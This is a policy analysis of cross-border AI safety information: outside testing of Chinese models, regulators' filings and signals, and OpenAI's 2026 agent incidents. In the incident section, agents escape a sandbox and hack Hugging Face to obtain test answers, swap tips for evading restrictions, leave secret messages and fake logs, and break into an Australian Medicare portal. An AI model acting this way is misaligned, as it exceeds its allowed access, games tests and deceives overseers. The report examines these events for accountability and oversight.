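Outsiders can answer some questions about an open model without the developer's help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. In a report dated about three weeks after the model's release, the center judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of an Anthropic model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on software.

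CAISI filled gaps in Z.ai's disclosures and also checked the company's claims. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Z.ai had also said that the model's coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Because the US government published the results, other governments got an independent safety report on a Chinese model whose developer had not written one.

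Testers can sometimes evaluate a model without its weights. In July 2026 the British and American institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before the planned release of its weights. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited them to a selection of tests. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

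Even a perfect test of a released model would not show whether accidents happened during training or what the developer knew when it decided to release the model. Stanford CRFM found that companies with open models were more transparent on average, yet Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all ranked in the bottom half.

Open weights also create the danger that officials are trying to measure. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies. A test completed three weeks after release may help a government prepare its defenses, but it comes too late to change the release. Z.ai's decision to hold back the GLM-5.3 weights was safer for the public, but foreign testers had to wait or rely on the company's own service.

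Access to open weights can substitute for disclosure, but it mainly helps American officials. They can download China's best open models, while the strongest American models are closed and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Chinese officials therefore depend much more on what American companies write. Smaller countries may be unable to use even open weights, because testing a leading model takes expensive chips and specialists.

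### What an American reader can conclude from Chinese silence

A company's silence is stronger evidence that it has not tested for severe risks when companies that test usually publish. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers test. If only five of them publish, 45 of the 95 silent companies have tested, so a silent company has a 47 percent chance of having done so. If 45 publish, only five of the 55 silent companies have tested, and the chance falls to 9 percent. Silence from a US company would be a bad sign because US companies that test usually publish, but Chinese companies publish so rarely that silence reveals very little about whether they test.

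By August 2026, for example, Z.ai was delaying GLM-5.3 because of cyber risk, so someone at the company had presumably been studying the problem. But an American official who read its documents on GLM-5.2 that June might have concluded that the company paid no attention to cyber risk.

The official can draw a firmer conclusion about commitments. Without a published framework, nobody outside a company knows what would make it stop or can accuse it of breaking its own rules. That is a good reason to ask for more and to keep testing Chinese models, but not to assume hostile intent. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats advanced Chinese AI as a threat to US national security. Evidence about military ties or hacking ability could support that view, but missing safety documents add little support, because a careful company that simply followed Chinese law might not publish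 them either.

### What a Chinese reader can conclude from American volume

A Chinese official can learn a lot from American safety documents about which dangers the companies look for and how close their models have come to the limits the companies set. Admissions of failure deserve the most trust. A document's length is a much weaker reason for trust, because the law now requires some of the pages and no company on the Safety Index earned better than a C+ overall.

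The US documents also leave out military use, which may worry China most. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, but California does not require them to assess the government's lawful use of their models. The companies may not know enough about that use to describe it. When journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children in Iran, he said he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

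The official also can't assume that a published limit will hold. The same four companies have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development unilaterally, and some of their frameworks allow looser safeguards if competitors don't take similar precautions. When Chinese competitors publish nothing about their safeguards, an American company can more easily argue that its rivals have none and that it can relax its own.

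## Who learned what from the OpenAI agent incidents of 2026?

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was using for internal research and testing broke into or misused other organizations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by browsing the web and running programs. Four of the incidents involved Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models; a German-language website for programmers; the software registry RubyGems; and a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Somebody other than OpenAI gave the first public account of each. The Hugging Face incident is the only one of these four that OpenAI is known to have reported to an AI regulator.

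### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. Arnold and Llerena write that its researchers had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had come across a message board that agents were using, and that 700 had joined the attack.

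The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That weekend was July 11–12 at the latest, because Hugging Face announced the breach on Thursday, July 16. Hugging Face had caught the attack itself and told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified them as its own on July 21. It is unclear when OpenAI found out.

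The European Commission probably knew about the OpenAI incident before the public did. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had a similar incident, had informed it of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public". Before OpenAI's role was public, other governments could read only that an unidentified AI system had attacked Hugging Face. Any head start the Commission had was less than two weeks, and after July 21 any official could follow the story in the press or in the OECD's public incident monitor, whose entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) has that date.

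A regulator in Brussels had a report on OpenAI's agents, but officials in California, the company's home state, thought they had no right to one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at the Assembly committee's hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

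California could still investigate, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an inquiry into the attack. The inquiry may give the state far more detail than an incident report would have. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for key records, but had little success.

### Did either law require a report?

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, which rules out three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined whether the incident met this fourth definition and found each part uncertain.

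Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have practiced deception by trying to pass a test with stolen answers, but they could not tell from public information whether the agents had hidden anything. The law's exclusion for tests of deception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena considered the requirement of a higher catastrophic risk the hardest to satisfy, because the attack did little financial damage and almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do.

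The evidence of deception grew stronger a month later, when METR reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to deceiving a developer than stealing test answers is. Whether the incidents involved catastrophic risk is still an open question. One argument for reporting them is that SB 53 counts a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents had carried out a small one. But Hugging Face's losses were far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The state's reading is defensible, though the faked logs make it harder to defend than it was in July.

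State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 but has called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

In Europe, the argument is mainly about Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

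OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released, which counts in its favor. But DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. This is probably the best argument for the duty, because it does not depend on an unusual reading of "market". This argument would not apply to an incident involving only unreleased models.

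Two broader arguments might bring the incidents under the Act. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though lawmakers were presumably thinking of tests that developers deliberately run there. Second, the Commission told MLex (2026) that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

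The law would also have to treat the harm as serious. A break-in at another company fits the European code's category of cybersecurity breaches better than any of the four harms in the Act itself, and OpenAI has signed the code. OpenAI's report of the attack doesn't settle the legal question, because a company can file as a precaution. The Commission could not yet fine anyone in July, but Hugging Face had already called in law enforcement, so OpenAI had little to gain from keeping quiet.

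### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

OpenAI allowed the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack, but limited what they could investigate. In late August they published a report that gave the public, and any foreign government, much of the available detail about how the agents behaved.

The investigators could examine only 18 days, from June 26 through July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. The 18-day period began after the RubyGems and Medicare incidents and after agents had started posting on the German-language website. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the relevant safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

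Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly addressed OpenAI's organizational failures. A foreign government would have the same complaint, since it could learn from the report what a large group of agents might do, but not whether OpenAI had ignored warnings or could prevent it from happening again.

### The German-language website

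In May, thousands of OpenAI agents began using DSEwiki, a little-used site that anyone can edit. They were allowed to read it but not to post, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They left about 18,000 messages, exchanging answers to test questions and tips for getting around their restrictions.

Outside researchers published their findings on September 4, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the site the same day. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5. According to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company's leaders had already known for weeks. The exact date of discovery is not public.

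News organizations disagree about whether OpenAI reported the incident to the Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier took questions about the website on September 7. The Brussels Times, with the Belgian news agency Belga, reported that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Agence France-Presse and the Spanish agency EFE ran similar stories, published as *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) in Deccan Chronicle and *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) in ABC Color. The Next Web, citing Reuters, added that Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent the report.

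Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the use of the German-language website.

The agencies' stories are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all depend on the same spokesperson, Regnier. Agence France-Presse quotes him as saying, "We have indeed received an incident report", without specifying which incident. He could have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, and journalists who had just asked about the website could easily have misunderstood him. Euractiv's version is slightly more likely to be right, because it wrote later and was checking with the Commission which incidents OpenAI had reported. But Regnier's words fit both accounts, so the conflict is unresolved.

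An official in Tokyo or Beijing who followed the European press that month could not have found out whether OpenAI had filed a report with the Commission, let alone what was in it. It was also unclear whether OpenAI had to file one. The Next Web notes that the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the reporting deadlines in the European code clearly applied.

### RubyGems

Outside researchers also revealed the RubyGems incident, a week after the German one became public. On September 11 they reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted the registry, which programmers use to share ready-made software, and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. It is unclear when the company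 first learned of the activity.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. There may have been nothing to report if OpenAI's account is correct, but the case for a report is much stronger if the researchers are correct. Even then, an attempted break-in that caused no damage might not qualify as a "serious incident". Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the term narrowly.

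In this case, the reporting system gave the Commission no clear advantage over anyone else. Its officials could question OpenAI privately, but they first had to know there was something to ask about, and the researchers had made their findings public. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed more cases and announced an internal framework for reporting such behavior faster.

### What Canberra knew and when

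The Medicare incident is the best documented of the four from a government's side. On November 23, Australia's minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in response to a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them.

OpenAI had asked an agent to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent could not find the published figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal held totals on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

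| Date in Australia | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19, early morning (June 18 in the United States) | The agent gained access to the portal | Nobody in the Australian government |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | OpenAI |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public | OpenAI; nobody at the agency had noticed the email |
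| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Cybersecurity staff found the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| September 14 | The agency's security chief told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability" | Some of the agency's executives |
| September 15 | Staff confirmed that the vulnerability was real | The same agency |
| About September 19 | The news reached the prime minister's office, national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute | The center of government |
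| September 22 | OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing | Officials now felt confident about what the agent had done |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public | Everyone |

Albanese said the access occurred on June 18. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that he announced it in New York after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and criticized both the delay and the use of a generic email address.

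Almost 12 weeks passed between the break-in and OpenAI's email. For nearly eight of them, OpenAI had apparently not recorded the incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it discovered the activity in mid-August, while reviewing its models' earlier behavior because of the Hugging Face attack. Australia may therefore have been warned because Hugging Face, an unrelated company, caught a separate intrusion. The remaining four weeks are harder to excuse, since OpenAI knew by then which government's system was involved.

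Australian government staff also lost time, taking almost 36 hours to notice the email and about another week to tell the prime minister's office. The wording may have added to the delay, because OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" and such inboxes receive many routine messages on that subject. OpenAI did explain, however, that its own model had found a way in and read internal files.

OpenAI's email was also more reassuring than its later account. In September, the company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. EconoTimes reported in October that OpenAI had said the model obtained credentials. OpenAI may have learned more after sending the email, but a government that relied on it would have underestimated the breach. Gallagher said that officials were not confident they understood the agent's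 actions until the briefing on September 22.

The emails and messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. OpenAI could publish the facts at any time, which gave it some influence over a foreign government's response. Now that parliament has the correspondence, the public can read more about what OpenAI told Canberra than about what it told Brussels.

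### Did one government's regulator warn another?

There is no clear public evidence that any government learned of an incident on its own territory from another government's regulator. The best evidence available is Australia's released correspondence, in which the government first learns of the incident from OpenAI's email. If Brussels or Washington had warned Canberra in August, the prime minister's office probably would not have been the last to hear. Intelligence agencies may have exchanged warnings that the government would not release, but the nine-day delay makes that unlikely.

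The regulators may also have had nothing to pass on. The break-in hurt nobody, so California's law gave OpenAI little reason to report it. The European rules might have covered it as a cybersecurity breach, but the agent ran on an internal model, and it is disputed whether those rules apply to testing before release. It is unknown whether OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident involving Australia before it told Australia.

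The European Commission could in principle have shared the Hugging Face report with the United States, if the US had a suitable regulator and a confidentiality arrangement. OpenAI's public statement on July 21 soon made sharing it less urgent. The Commission still had questions of its own, and in October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their breaches, including whether the breaches had affected any organizations based in the EU, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission is the only AI regulator known to have received a report on the attack, and three months later it was apparently still unsure whether anyone in the EU had been harmed.

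These cases barely tested the rules for sharing filings between governments, because few filings existed to share. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. As long as they do, even a government with excellent access to a foreign regulator's files may still have to wait for a victim or a researcher to notice an incident.

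### The incidents by channel

| Channel | Hugging Face | German-language website | RubyGems | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public account | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI named itself on July 21 | Outside researchers and Reuters, September 4 | Outside researchers, September 11 | Australia's prime minister, September 24 |
| Report to the EU AI Office | Yes | Sources conflict | No, as of September 18 | None known |
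| Report to California | Not required, according to the state | None known | None known | None known |
| Direct notice from OpenAI to the affected government | Not applicable; the victim was a company | None known | None known | Email on September 10 |
| Warning from another government's regulator | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Detailed documents published later | METR and Redwood Research's report, late August | The researchers' findings | The researchers' findings | Government emails and texts, November 23 |

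The table covers four incidents at one American company, which is a small and unusual sample. They are public because a victim, a researcher or a later review found them, so the table omits any incident that nobody noticed or that a company and a regulator handled quietly. Confidential sharing would work best in the cases handled quietly, which outsiders are least likely to hear about.

All four incidents began before the Commission could fine developers, so companies may report more readily now. None of the incidents injured anyone. A death would fall much more clearly under both the European and Californian rules, and would give governments a stronger reason to warn one another. The only government known to have had its own systems breached was a close American ally, whose prime minister could reach OpenAI's chief executive by phone. If an agent had entered a Chinese government portal instead,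 OpenAI would have had to decide whom to tell in Beijing, and perhaps whether to ask Washington first.

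## What can outsiders infer from a regulator's visible actions?

A regulator that reads a worrying filing may question the developer, open an investigation or hold up a product. Foreign officials can often see the reaction but not the filing. How much they can learn from the reaction depends on how often the regulator takes the same steps without any bad news.

### What a regulator does in public

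| Visible act | What it may reveal | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A spokesperson confirms or denies a report | Whether a company filed anything | The spokesperson meant a different incident |
| Information request | What officials don't know or don't believe | A survey of the whole industry |
| Formal investigation | Officials suspect a breach of the law | Pressure from politicians |
| Fine | Which rule the company broke | The breach concerned paperwork, not danger |
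| Change to a list of covered models | A model has crossed a threshold | Officials have caught up with an old model |
| Registration date | When officials approved a product | The company applied late |
| Product withdrawal | Someone found a serious problem | A dispute over privacy or copyright |
| Delayed launch in one region | Officials there had doubts | Trade politics, or the lack of a local partner |

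Of a regulator's visible actions, a spokesperson's answer comes closest to revealing whether a company has filed a report. When a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal report on the RubyGems incident, every foreign government learned something about the AI Office's confidential files. Because the Commission has now confirmed receiving one report and denied receiving another, journalists could also infer something from a refusal to discuss the next. US agencies sometimes avoid this problem by refusing to confirm or deny that certain records exist, whether or not they do.

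The legal grounds for an action depend on the regulator's powers and may not match the danger officials have in mind. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency was investigating safety incidents but had to treat them as possible harm to consumers. A foreign reader who knew only the legal grounds might have expected a case about misleading advertising.

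Withdrawals are just as easy to misread. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores a day after Italy's data protection authority asked the company how it handled personal data. The dispute was about privacy, but an official abroad who saw only the withdrawal might have suspected that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after delaying it at the US government's request, according to the German broadcaster DW. In June, President Trump had ordered federal reviews of the most powerful models, so officials may have found a problem, or the new procedure may have taken time. Outsiders could not infer the model's risks from the launch either. That same month, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol attacked Hugging Face with their cyber filters off, and a review of the public version would not necessarily have covered that use.

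### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The public learned about the AI Office's questions in stages. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal letters to August 24, 2026, and says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Two days later, Virkkunen described the topics but named no companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission had also written to more than 30 companies about copyright.

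The companies' names became public more than six weeks after the first letters. By October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had reported that the Commission was seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) attributes this to Virkkunen and adds that several unnamed Chinese companies also received binding requests.

In a speech in Dublin on October 14, Virkkunen listed security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, again without naming anyone (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the Commission's inquiries to the AI agents that had hacked outside organizations.

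It is unclear whether the AI Office wrote to the two companies once or twice. Virkkunen's topics in October closely match those she gave in August, which suggests she was describing the same letters. But according to Stanciuc, Bloomberg dated the requests about the break-ins to October, and a Commission spokesperson later described much more specific questions. Most likely, the AI Office sent a general letter in August and a second letter in October about the break-ins. If so, a foreign official who took the Dublin speech as a list of what had gone wrong at OpenAI would be reading too much into a general questionnaire.

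### What the questions imply about earlier filings

Developers that signed the European code should already have described their security measures and the influence of outside evaluators in their Model Reports. The AI Office may have asked again because the descriptions were vague, because it wanted evidence, or because the reports didn't cover the models that had broken out.

The security questions fit the last explanation best. On October 9, according to Constantin, Virkkunen told the independent experts on the Commission's advisory Scientific Panel that these questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and a Model Report mainly describes a model that the developer is putting on the market. The requests to Chinese companies may have a simpler cause, since a company that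 hasn't signed the code has not promised to send a Model Report.

OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents that the AI Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews article. This is more direct evidence, but the summary does not say what was missing or whether the documents included OpenAI's incident report on Hugging Face.

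More detail emerged in November from a spokesperson's account, relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission's further questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

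The question about numbers suggests that the AI Office suspected it had not heard about every incident. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel had raised the same worry with Virkkunen. But officials also ask questions they already know the answer to, to see whether a company is honest. The question about effects in the EU may be one of these, because an anonymous Commission official had already told Euronews that the Hugging Face attack affected the EU market. An outsider can't tell whether such a question is meant to get missing information or to test the company. The question about monitoring probably wasn't prompted by a filing, since the spokesperson linked it to reports about the industry.

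The public accounts leave out the exact wording of the questions, the companies' replies and the names of the Chinese recipients. They also don't show whether the AI Office asked about the Medicare portal, which would have interested Australia most.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission might open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers. An investigation would be stronger evidence than the requests because officials would have read the companies' answers before opening it.

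A decision not to investigate would be harder to interpret, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers accidents during testing. The Commission might drop the matter because the replies reassured it, or because its lawyers concluded that the Act didn't apply.

### Release and registration dates in China

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its AI features for phones and other devices, in the United States in October 2024. Beijing's cyberspace office announced that Apple Intelligence had been registered in July 2026, about 21 months later. Registration usually takes two to five months for a newly developed Chinese model, so a foreign official could reasonably suspect that something unusual had happened.

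The dates fit several explanations for the delay. Apple needed a Chinese partner because OpenAI, whose chatbot it uses elsewhere, doesn't offer its services in China. Officials may have disliked some of the model's answers. Press reports in 2025 blamed the trade dispute between Washington and Beijing. The July notice also covered six other services that run on phones, so the office may have spent the time deciding how to regulate the whole category. None of these explanations involves weapons or loss of control, which the registration tests barely address.

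The date a service opens to the public can suggest when officials approved it. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until August 31, about two weeks after China's rules on generative AI took effect. Several competitors opened theirs the same day. Observers could infer that officials had just approved a group of services, months before the government published its first national list of registered services.

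A foreign official who sees a model appear before its registration should not assume that the developer has defied the regulator. China's rules cover services offered to the public in China, so a developer can publish a model's weights for download without registering a service. The registry may also show an earlier model's date, since models can share an entry, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 do.

### How far should an action change an estimate?

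Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much an observation should change someone's estimate. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer had a serious incident this year. The regulator acts visibly in 60 percent of cases with an incident and in 10 percent of cases without one. If the government sees the regulator act, the chance of an incident is

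(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60 percent.

If the regulator stays silent, the chance is

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10 percent.

Now suppose the law requires companies to report only a quarter of serious incidents. The regulator doesn't know about the rest, so it acts in only 10 percent of all serious incidents. The table shows both versions for 1,000 imaginary cases, 200 of which involve an incident.

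| | All incidents reportable | A quarter reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, regulator acts | 120 | 45 |
| Incident, regulator silent | 80 | 155 |
| No incident, regulator acts | 80 | 80 |
| No incident, regulator silent | 720 | 720 |
| Chance of an incident after action | 60% | 36% |
| Chance of an incident after silence | 10% | 18% |

Under the narrower law, silence lowers the estimate only from 20 to about 18 percent. A government would be wrong to find silence reassuring, because the regulator would have said nothing about most incidents anyway.

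Officials can also make the opposite mistake by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose they see an information request, raise their estimate to 60 percent, and then see a formal investigation. If they treated the investigation as independent evidence of the same strength, they would raise the estimate to 90 percent. But if the regulator always follows a request with an investigation, the investigation adds no new information and the estimate should stay at 60 percent.

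In the European case, the break-ins were already public knowledge, so the requests could change an outsider's estimate only of things still hidden, such as further incidents. Outsiders can infer even less about safety from the copyright letters, which went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the recipients had not published their training-data summaries or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

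### Hidden incidents in anonymous totals

California's yearly reports on critical safety incidents will leave out company names, but the totals may still reveal confidential information because the law covers few companies. Suppose it covers six, the public knows of three incidents, and the state reports a total of four. Outsiders could easily infer that one incident remained secret.

That conclusion holds only if companies reported all three known incidents and the state counted them. If the total includes only two of them, there were two secret incidents, and if it includes none, all four were secret. If each known incident had an even chance of meeting the legal definition, all three would meet it one time in eight. California has already said that the Hugging Face attack fell below its threshold, so the best-known incident of 2026 may not appear in its total. SB 53 also lets members of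 the public report incidents, so the state could mistakenly count the same event twice.

Suppose a foreign government knew that exactly one incident was secret. Without other information, it could only give each of the six companies a one-in-six chance of being responsible. One more detail could identify the company, for example if the government learned from the report that the incident involved a biology model and only one of the six had such a model. Each company can also narrow the list because it knows what it reported, and a government close to one of them could ask.

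Small counts for rare causes of death can also identify individuals, so the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholds death counts below 10 in its public database. California could likewise report "fewer than five" incidents. That would protect companies better, but a foreign reader could no longer tell a year with four incidents from a year with none.

### Why the signals can mislead

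Europe's reporting rules may be nearly as narrow as California's. If companies don't have to report future incidents, as Herbosch and Bastians fear, the AI Office will often be silent because it has received no report.

A regulator may lack the staff to react. In July 2026, the EU AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The AI Office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* estimate from late September of about 40 people in the AI safety unit.

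In the invented example, if a staff shortage halved the regulator's rate of response to incidents from 60 to 30 percent, the estimated probability of an incident after silence would be 16 percent instead of 10. Slow work also makes silence less informative. Even if the Commission opens an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in December, it will have taken about five months to do so, so a few weeks of silence are very weak evidence that no incident occurred.

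A regulator may also act on information that didn't come from a developer's filing. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The AI Office could now question a developer because an employee or customer contacted it, and foreign officials might wrongly assume that the developer itself had admitted a problem.

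Politics can influence both whether a regulator acts and when it tells the public. In early October, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, was publicly criticizing enforcement of the AI Act. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic within days. Voss's criticism might explain that timing, but it came too late to explain the August letters. Those might partly be a response to a July open letter in which think tanks, members of the European Parliament and AI experts urged the AI Office to use its powers actively.

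In the invented example, a regulator under that kind of pressure might act in 40 percent of cases where there was no incident, instead of 10 percent. A visible action would then raise the estimate only to 27 percent. Pressure can also make a regulator hold back. Uuk reports that the US government opposes international regulation of AI and that von der Leyen and her colleagues have been weighing the economic and geopolitical costs of stricter rules. A regulator's silence about an American company could therefore reflect caution toward Washington.

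Regulators also know that foreign governments, investors and hackers are watching them. They can send the same letter to every developer so that nobody can tell which one worries the regulator, or they can ask their questions by phone. They may delay an announcement until a company has fixed a weakness, because an earlier announcement would alert attackers. They may publicize a minor case to frighten other companies. If a regulator acted equally often with and without an incident, outsiders could not use its actions to tell whether one had occurred, and the estimate would stay at 20 percent.

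Even a developer's absence from the list of those sent questions is ambiguous, because the Commission left out some developers it was already talking to. An omitted company may have satisfied the AI Office, escaped its attention, or already told it about something serious.

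## What reaches foreign governments through leaks and compelled release?

No AI safety filing appears to have leaked publicly from the EU's AI Office, a US state or the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is weak evidence that the filings are secure, because most are recent and a spy agency that had stolen one would keep quiet.

Hackers could steal a filing. An official or an employee of the developer could disclose it without permission. A court, legislature or records law could also force its release.

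Hackers have already broken into the European Commission, which includes the AI Office. The Commission detected the attack on October 22, 2026, and it disrupted several internal applications for around ten days. The full extent of the damage was still unclear four weeks later (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, 2026). The Commission then warned users of its EU Academy website about a data leak (ABC News, *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack*, 2026), which exposed their names and email addresses (Kovacs, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, 2026). There is no public evidence that the attackers reached the AI Office's files, so breaches of other regulators are a better guide to what such a theft might involve.

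### Vaccine documents

In late 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) held Pfizer and BioNTech's application for their COVID-19 vaccine and its staff's emails about the application. CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, reports that hackers posed as colleagues in emails to selected employees and installed malware that let them read the agency's mail. In one message they found the token a new user needed to set up two-step login. They used it to register their own device and went unnoticed for more than a month.

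The European Medicines Agency said the intruders had breached one application and opened other organizations' documents. Reuters (2021) relayed a Dutch newspaper's report that a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies were responsible. The newspaper's sources said the intruders were less interested in the vaccine itself than in which countries were buying it and how much. A spy who broke into an AI regulator might likewise care more about a developer's customers or plans than about its safety tests.

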